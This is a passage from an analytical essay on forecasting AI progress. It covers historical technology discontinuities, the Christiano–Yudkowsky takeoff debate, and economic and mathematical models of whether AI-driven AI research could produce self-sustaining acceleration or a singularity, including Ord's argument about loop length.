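Another approach is to count jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend a development arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of at least 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

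The survey covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years' worth of progress, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large and robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced a jump of roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

These shares are too high for technology in general, because the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous change (AI Impacts, 2019). They treat the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on LessWrong, counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and estimates that perhaps 4 would qualify as large and robust. The number of discontinuities also depends on the choice of trend line. For example, the size of British warships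 shows several if the earlier trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is a curve that steepens towards infinity.

The survey also misses jumps the size of recent ones in AI. A rise of 5.9 ECI points in three months would count as a ten-year discontinuity only if the index had previously been gaining less than 0.6 points a year, and it was rising several times faster. If training compute quadruples every year, a tenfold compute-equivalent gain is worth about 1.7 years of compute growth. AI Impacts also found no ten-year discontinuity from AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew wide attention to neural networks. A jump equal to one or two years of progress could overtake safety preparations in a field that moves this fast, but it would be far too small for the survey to count.

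Some discontinuities were followed by a lasting change in the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material set a record in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. A new method can therefore cause an acceleration as well as a jump.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a reason to expect few large jumps in AI. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. A system slightly worse than an extremely powerful AI would already be enormously useful, so it would transform the economy before the more powerful one arrived. Christiano's testable prediction is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first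 doubles within a single year.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to smooth progress, since humans achieved far more than chimpanzees after a fairly small change in the brain. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness. He argues that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying to improve.

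Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied in a 2021 written debate that although every breakthrough has precursors, those precursors do not have proportionate effects. A nuclear reactor just below the critical point yields little power, even if it becomes critical an hour later. The protein-prediction system AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. He takes evolution as evidence that a small change in design can unlock a very general ability. Regulation and slow adoption could also keep weaker AI systems from transforming the economy before a much stronger one appears.

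They disagree largely about whether usefulness rises steadily with technical quality or only once quality passes a threshold. AI Impacts' data give Christiano some support. There were large discontinuities in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the 6 trends in measures closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can process in a day. The sample is small and far from random, and a benchmark score could belong in either group.

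The reasoning models fit parts of both views. A weaker version, step-by-step prompting, came first, as Christiano would expect, but the index still jumped. The jump was tiny compared with the one Yudkowsky fears, so it is weak evidence about whether he is right.

### Probability, size and date

At the end of 2023, a forecaster could have used the compute-equivalent gains to set a range of possible jump sizes, and the historical survey to put a low probability on a jump of ten years or more. The survey gives no rate for smaller jumps, so the forecaster would have had to judge how likely researchers were to find a new method. If the forecaster put that chance at 30 per cent a year until someone found one, the probability of the jump would be 30 per cent in the first year, 21 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the third, leaving a 34 per cent chance that it would take longer.

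Such a forecast can still guide precautions. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. To set the buffer, developers need to know how large a sudden gain could be, but not when it will come.

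## When AI research by AI speeds itself up

AI systems now do part of the research that produces new methods, so AI can help to improve itself, as Good imagined. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Most theories of AI acceleration are about which effect is stronger, and their mathematics comes from an economic model of research that is decades older than today's AI.

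### Jones's growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI in the form

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, as measured by the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour.

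The two exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress to labour. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

The other exponent, 1−β, measures how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β (beta) is positive and labour stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. At β = 0.5, for example, it halves each time A quadruples. Research could speed itself up without help from AI only if β were negative, making 1−β greater than 1. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors estimate that 1−β is well below 1, and studies of software and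 AI algorithms also find that past progress alone is not enough to make research speed up. Steady progress has therefore required more and more researchers.

### Adding AI labour

AI changes this because better algorithms produce more capable systems, which can do research. Cunningham and colleagues add a variable for capability, C, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and let it contribute to research alongside human labour. Higher algorithmic efficiency, A, now affects further progress both directly, as before, and by making AI more capable.

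The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 1.2 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.35 per cent. The path through AI then has a strength of 1.2 × 0.35 = 0.42. If the direct path has a strength of 0.3, the total elasticity is 0.72. Acceleration is self-sustaining if, with labour and compute fixed,

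direct path + path through AI > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the speed of progress divided by the level already reached. At a total of 0.72, a 1 per cent rise in the level raises the speed by 0.72 per cent, so the growth rate falls. At 1.2, the same rise in the level raises the speed by 1.2 per cent, so the growth rate increases. The table shows the three cases for an invented example in which the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

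| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If the elasticities total less than 1, progress continues but slows down. If they total exactly 1, it is exponential. If the total stayed at 1.5, growth would reach infinity after 41 months. But the elasticities may fall as other inputs run short, and the acceleration would then be a temporary growth spurt.

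The condition concerns how much each further improvement in AI speeds up research, not how much AI helps researchers today. If AI doubled every researcher's output and then stopped becoming more useful, progress would speed up once. If β is positive, diminishing returns would then gradually bring the growth rate back down.

The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that raise economic output. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI progress on most other work continued at the old pace.

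### Three factors to measure

Nobody can easily measure how past algorithmic progress affects the difficulty of new progress. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by combining human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort. The condition can then be rearranged as

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

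In Jones's symbols, the returns to research are λ/β. Progress is steady when growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The returns then equal the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort, so a forecaster can estimate them without knowing λ or β separately. This is exact only while progress is steady, so the estimate becomes less reliable once progress accelerates.

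The forecaster estimates the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by spending. A company that spends its money well would move it from salaries to chips if an extra dollar achieved more there, so each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. If staff numbers double in a year and compute grows 3.3-fold, with a third of the money going to staff and the rest to compute, research effort grows about 2.8-fold.

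How research effort responds to capability is the hardest of the three to measure. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say the most uncertain relationship in the model is how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress.

### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the figure for research effort on yearly growth in staff at the leading companies, which was two- to threefold, and in the world's stock of AI chips, which was about 3.3-fold.

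They estimate that the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data on how the ECI rises with training compute. Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points, and each tenfold increase about 15. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI as much as doubling compute. To calculate the elasticity, they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so that one point on the index counts as one unit of growth in capability.

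The remaining factor, x, is the proportional rise in research effort for each ECI point. The condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

which holds when x exceeds about 0.15, the threshold of 15 per cent given at the start. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

To estimate the actual uplift, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. They treat the uplift at that point as zero because studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Spread over those 16 points, that gives the estimate of 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The loop's strength is then about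 0.56, a little over half of the required 1. Reaching 1 would have taken a nearly twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers estimated it themselves. Human labour is also only part of research effort, so making people four times as productive raises the total by less. Both errors would make the true loop weaker than 0.56. But 9 per cent is an average, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the early ones. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

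The estimate could also be wrong because the two numbers may describe different models. The survey of engineers appears in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point increase is measured up to Opus 4.8. If the engineers were using a model that scored higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point would be smaller.

### How easily the verdict reverses

The calibration assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The figures below, which do not appear in the paper, repeat its calculation with these alternatives and leave the other inputs unchanged. The twofold uplift is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, 1.4 to 2.

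| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Returns to research | Threshold for x | Loop strength with twofold uplift | Loop strength with fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and the fourfold uplift is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold uplift is not. The conclusion therefore depends on two numbers that researchers know only to within a factor of two or three.

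Some combinations are more plausible than others, because the inputs must also fit the observed rise in the ECI. The best score rose by 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 17 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 6.5 points for each unit of growth on the natural-log scale, that accounts for 9 to 10 points a year. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds 7, for a total of 16 to 17, which matches the observed rate well. A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would add 15 points, for a total of 24 or 25, which is much too fast.

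To keep the tenfold figure, a forecaster would have to lower the 6.5 to about 4.5. The loop with a fourfold uplift would then have a strength of about 0.8, which is below 1 but closer to it than in the original calibration. The strength could still exceed 1 if training compute had recently grown by less than about 2.2-fold a year, and there are few public data on training compute since 2024. The match with the record is also weaker evidence than it appears, because newer models in Epoch AI's data have both more compute and better algorithms. If the regression does not separate the two effects, 6.5 is too high.

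A second way to estimate x does not rely on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. An AI company can get more AI research either by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. Older work on trading training compute for the compute used to run a model implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate x by multiplying this figure by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers.

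They do not know that share, but the method shows how large it would have to be for x to reach 0.15. At 30 per cent per point, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of the research budget. At 15 per cent, even the entire budget would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. But it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

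The budget share is therefore useful to track. Companies already have it in their accounts, and a rise towards one half would bring the threshold within reach even if nobody could agree on how productive AI makes researchers.

### What happens after full automation

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had earlier asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that the amount of hardware then stays fixed and only software improves. Software here includes algorithms, training data and scaffolds.

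They illustrate the loop with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of copies grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. If that pattern continued without limit, the software's efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

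Eth and Davidson express the difference as r, another measure of the returns to research. It is the number of times the quality of software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. With full automation and fixed hardware, doubling the quality of software doubles the AI workforce, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the loop accelerates if r is greater than 1.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional approach as inferring the strength of a future feedback loop from historical growth rates. On this approach, if algorithms improved faster than research effort grew, returns were high enough for such a loop to keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, and most of these estimates measure effort by the number of researchers.

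| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They trust the figure for image recognition most. The last figure is much weaker, since it is just a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

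From these figures they reach a best guess of 1 to 4. They allow up to a factor of two for enhancements after training, which multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while compute was growing quickly, and researchers with fixed hardware could run fewer experiments. No measurement supports the size of these adjustments, which together affect the result as much as the data do.

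Different values of r within the remaining range lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month. At r = 0.5, software improves about 13-fold in a year. At r = 1, it improves about 4,000-fold, and at r = 2, improvement in the model becomes infinite in less than four months. The real process has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away they are.

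Even a feedback loop that gradually slows could be dangerous at first. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings give a roughly 30-fold improvement in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare to the current yearly gain from hardware and software combined. This improvement would come when AI systems could already do all AI research.

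Their estimate and the 2026 calibration conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues find returns to research of about 1, within the range of 0.5 to 2. In their calculation, the loop falls short of the threshold mainly because each improvement in AI still adds too little to research effort. Full automation would remove much of that shortfall and bring the result close to the threshold, where a small error in the estimated returns could change the conclusion.

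### How fast and how far

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turn this reasoning into probabilities. Their model has four main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the value of r, the distance to the limits of what software can achieve, and the loss of productivity when many AI researchers work in parallel. They choose a range for each input and run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

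Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20 per cent. A year of progress here means the combined progress from compute and software in a year at recent rates, although in their scenario it all comes from software.

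These probabilities apply only once AI has automated AI research, so they don't give the chance of such a year by a certain date. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) 8 per cent, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency. The survey's numbers are lower partly because respondents doubted that enough automation would arrive by then.

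Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that a million-fold improvement in software could turn 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as humans into 30 million superintelligent systems that think 120 times as fast as humans.

A serious objection to this work is that a simple model can obscure how little anyone knows about its inputs. The core calculation takes only a few lines of code, but its output depends heavily on how far software is from its limits. Estimates of how much software could improve beyond the learning efficiency of the human brain range from a factor of ten thousand to ten billion, or four to ten years of progress at recent rates. This range rests partly on interviews in which people with relevant expertise guessed the size of possible gains, and nothing in physics obviously rules out a much larger figure.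 Readers who see a simulation and a percentage may assume they are based on data, but the percentages largely reflect these guesses.

In the model's defence, forecasters who avoid explicit numbers make the same guesses without showing them, while a written model lets critics replace an input and see what changes. Davidson and Houlden also call theirs a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. The model is useful for finding out which inputs matter most, but the 60 and 20 per cent are best read as the judgement of two researchers who have long thought about the problem. Their ranges are probably also too narrow, which would make very small and very large explosions more likely than the published figures imply.

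### Hardware and investment

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops. The loop through software alone is the simplest and the classic example. AI could also help design better chips, and companies could use the income from AI to buy more chips. A loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself might do so with help from the others.

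Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for any number of connected research sectors. They replace the single elasticity with a matrix, a table of how strongly the level of each technology affects the speed of progress in every other. Here is an invented example with two sectors.

| | 1% better software | 1% better hardware |
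|---|---|---|
| Change in the speed of software progress | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| Change in the speed of hardware progress | +0.3% | +0.7% |

Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Suppose software improves by 4 per cent and hardware by 3 per cent. Software progress then speeds up by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4 per cent, and hardware progress by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 per cent. Each speedup is 1.1 times the improvement in its own sector, and 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Acceleration is self-sustaining when this eigenvalue exceeds 1, because progress in every sector then speeds up by a larger percentage than the technology has improved.

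Whether growth speeds up depends on the links between the sectors. If better hardware helped software research less (0.1 instead of 0.4), the largest eigenvalue would drop to 0.93 and growth would slow down. For two sectors that are each too weak alone, a quick test is whether the product of the two links (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1 (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

If the eigenvalue is only slightly above 1, growth accelerates slowly and an explosion may still be years away. At 1.1, the growth rate of software doubles only after software has improved about a thousandfold, which would take about four and a half years if software started by tripling every year. A forecaster who checks only whether the eigenvalue exceeds 1 would miss how weak this acceleration is.

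Investment adds further rows to the matrix. More capable AI raises economic output, part of that output pays for chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version that adds the strength of such economic loops to that of the research loop, and the sum has to exceed 1. They leave calibrating this version to future work, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops have to supply the other 0.44. Counting only the purchase of training compute, each ECI point would have to raise output by about 7 per cent.

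Current evidence shows nothing close to this for a whole economy. Among more than 5,000 executives in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

For a single AI company, with revenue in place of economic output, the result is much closer. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, or nearly 7 per cent per ECI point if the ECI rises by 17 points a year. This overstates the effect, because revenue also grows when customers find more uses for the abilities a model already has. If every company bought more chips at once, that would also push up their price. Yet investors often pay for computing power before the revenue arrives, so the loop can operate on expected sales as well as actual ones.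 Cunningham and colleagues think that such effects already operate inside companies and could speed up AI progress even without much impact on the wider economy.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, growth becomes singular within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not change this conclusion as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The six years are counted from the point at which software research is fully automated, not from today. The 5 per cent figure is more informative, because it suggests that AI would need to do only a small part of the work outside software for the combined loops to become explosive.

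## How the length of the loop shapes growth

In the equations for the research loop, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a better system before it can help build the next one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, examines this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He concludes that singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is much harder to achieve than economic models suggest, and that super-exponential growth without a singularity is much easier.

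### How long it takes to reach infinity

Ord begins without the delay. Let A be capability and f(A) the speed of progress at that level, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Growth is singular if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero at every level, or progress would stop partway.

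The table compares three choices of f in an invented example. Capability starts at 10, with constants chosen to give all three versions the same initial growth rate.

| Level reached | f = A | f = A log A | f = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 10,000 | 6.9 years | 3.2 years | 0.999 years |
| 100 million | 16.1 years | 4.8 years | just under 1 year |
| Infinity | never | never | 1 year |

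With f = A, the growth rate f(A)/A is constant, so growth is exponential. With f = A², A reaches infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the middle case, growth is super-exponential because the growth rate rises without limit, but each squaring of A takes another 1.6 years, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

Economists usually assume that f is a power of A. Any power above 1 then gives growth that is both super-exponential and singular, so their models cannot produce the middle case, which is super-exponential but not singular. Ord suggests that this case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Progress is then proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defended the same form in 2003, partly because he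 found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that few functions produce this kind of growth and that a modest rise in the difficulty of research could prevent it. His main argument is based on the length of the loop.

### Progress in generations

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder on every trip around the loop. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, so listeners hardly notice the separate increases. In AI development, one trip around the loop can take months or years.

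The generation time is the time needed to go once around the loop. If Aₙ is capability after n generations, a model with discrete steps is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If f = A² and A starts at 1, successive generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. With one generation per year, the stepwise process reaches 2 after the first year, by which time the solution to the continuous equation has gone to infinity. The stepwise process then grows very fast, but it stays finite at every date because only finitely many generations have passed and each has added a finite amount.

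Doubling time is therefore a poor substitute for generation time, because it can shrink towards zero even if the loop never gets shorter. In the sixth year of this example, capability rises by a factor of 3.3 million, or one doubling every 17 days, yet a generation still takes a year.

Ord then lets the generation time vary, and proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
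- Capability grows beyond every finite level as the generations continue.

Capability passes every level before a fixed date only if the Zeno condition holds and growth is unlimited. Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. If growth is limited, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. The two conditions together are sufficient, because infinitely many generations then fit in before a fixed date and raise capability past every level.

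Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly missing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The times (1 year, 6 months, 4 months and so on) add up to more than any finite number, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation instead takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because the times have a finite total and A still grows without limit.

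But singular growth can be slow on the timescales that matter to people. The singular example takes about 101 years to reach infinity. In little over two years, the process without a singularity grows from 1 to a 620-digit number, while the singular one gains about 2 units. So if we classify growth by whether it eventually reaches infinity, we can misjudge which of two processes is more dangerous over the next decade.

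### Solomonoff's and Moravec's machines

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple way to meet both conditions in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

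The table compares this with a loop that always takes two years and a hypothetical loop that shortens as in Solomonoff's example but never takes less than three months. The figures are multiples of the initial computing speed.

| Time | Solomonoff's loop | Three-month floor | Fixed two-year loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 4 |
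| 5 years | – | 512 | 4 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 8 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that computing speed need not double in each generation for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, ½, 2/9 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the generations take 2, 1, 2/3 years and so on, and the total grows without limit. Speed needs to grow only slightly faster than n for the total to be finite.

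Both models require chip makers to shorten the loop indefinitely. In Solomonoff's version, the tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes, including the design and manufacture of new chips. Past doublings also required growing amounts of labour and capital. Eth and Davidson considered a similar loop in software, where each AI system shortens the training of the next, but they did not suggest that training times could keep shrinking forever.

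### When the loop cannot get any shorter

The loops that could speed up AI differ greatly in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and improving a scaffold takes seconds. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so an agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon stop improving if the underlying model stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

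*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about delays in a version of Jones's equation with full automation. Without a delay, there is a singularity whenever r, the returns to research, exceeds 1. If better software reaches the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, however short, there is no singularity, but growth in the model is still extreme. The logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about r over each delay period. With r = 1.386, the paper's illustrative value, and a delay of six months, the number of digits in A would almost double every year.

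Ord considers a milder path plausible, in which every generation improves capability by the same proportion and the generation time falls until it reaches a floor. Growth then passes through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the loop, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential.
3. The loop reaches its minimum length, and capability grows exponentially again but much faster than before.
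4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the column with the three-month floor, the second phase ends after about three and a half years, and computing speed then doubles every three months. The figures are identical to Solomonoff's up to 3.75 years. A forecaster who extended that pattern would expect infinite speed at four years, when the actual speed would be 32 times its starting value. To predict the change to a constant doubling time, the forecaster would need to know why the loop cannot take less than three months.

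Growth also depends on how much each generation adds. If each adds a fixed amount, growth is linear once the loop reaches its minimum length. If the proportional gain rises from one generation to the next, as with f = A², growth stays super-exponential even after the loop stops shrinking. Ord offers no data to choose between these cases, so his four phases are a reasoned scenario rather than a forecast with a known error.

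A floor on the loop also limits what more staff and chips can achieve. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a loop in which an improvement speeds up research only after a delay τ. He defines a number R as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle when R exceeds 1. However much a company spends on research, their growth rate cannot exceed

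(ln R)/τ.

A small gain can grow at most R-fold in each cycle. At R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. Cutting the cycle to three months raises it to about fivefold. The limit applies to small deviations from an existing path, not to total capability, but it shows why a company with ample compute could still gain a lot from a shorter development cycle.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI systems improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. In his paper, he warns against taking comfort from this, because a uniform tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even without a singularity. A quantity that used to double every year would double about every five weeks. The speed f(A) would become 10 × f(A), which divides the time A takes to reach infinity by ten. If that time was infinite before, it still is, so a test for singular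 growth would not detect the speed-up.

### What measurements over a finite range can settle

The blow-up condition adds up time over every level of capability, up to infinity. Researchers can only measure f over the levels AI has already reached, which contribute a finite number of years whatever the measurements show. Whether the total is finite depends on the levels beyond those. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of f.

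The error can be large. In the case f = A log A from the first table, the elasticity of the speed of progress to capability is 1.43 at the starting level of 10. A forecaster who measured it perfectly and assumed it would stay constant would predict that capability becomes infinite after 2.3 years. A would actually be about 520 by then, and the elasticity would have dropped to 1.16 and would keep falling towards 1 without reaching it. The opposite error is also possible, since an elasticity below 1 today could rise above 1 later as AI takes over more of the research.

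Li and colleagues recall a famous failure of this kind. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. By October 2026, population growth had been slowing for decades. The length of the loop would have been a better guide than the curve. A human generation takes more than ten years and each parent has a limited number of children, so the population could not become infinite on any date.

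Measurements are still useful evidence. Ord would count an elasticity above 1 in favour of an explosion and one below 1 against it, but would also consider how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time can fall. When the elasticity is close to 1, ordinary measurement error can put the estimate on the wrong side. Burtsev adds that rapid progress alone is poor evidence of self-amplification, because it can come from more compute or staff, and that a newly self-amplifying loop may at first look like ordinary progress.

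Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more confident about what measurements can establish. They use the same integral in continuous time and add limits from physical resources:

dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × φ.

Here φ is the highest rate at which a facility can process information, given its power, cooling, memory and data connections. Φ(A) is how much progress a system at level A gets from a given amount of processing. If φ is finite and Φ grows at most in proportion to A, the theorem rules out a singularity.

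The condition on Φ is essential because a cap on power limits the amount of processing but not the progress from each bit, which depends on algorithms. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so a one-gigawatt facility can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. But if the progress from each bit grew in proportion to A², capability in the model would still reach infinity at constant power.

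Jafari and colleagues also propose to "certify" that growth is not singular by estimating the elasticity over a moving window of data. In one version of the test, failing to show that the elasticity exceeds 1 counts towards the certificate, provided that the resource limit also holds. Suppose the estimate is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3. The test could not reject an elasticity of 1 or less at the usual 5 per cent level, so this result could count towards the certificate even though the best estimate is above 1. A stricter version allows for this uncertainty, but the data still cover only a finite range, and the theorem needs its condition to hold at every higher level. Ord has the stronger argument here, because such a certificate is sound only if there are already grounds to believe that f will keep its present form.

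### When only the measure becomes infinite

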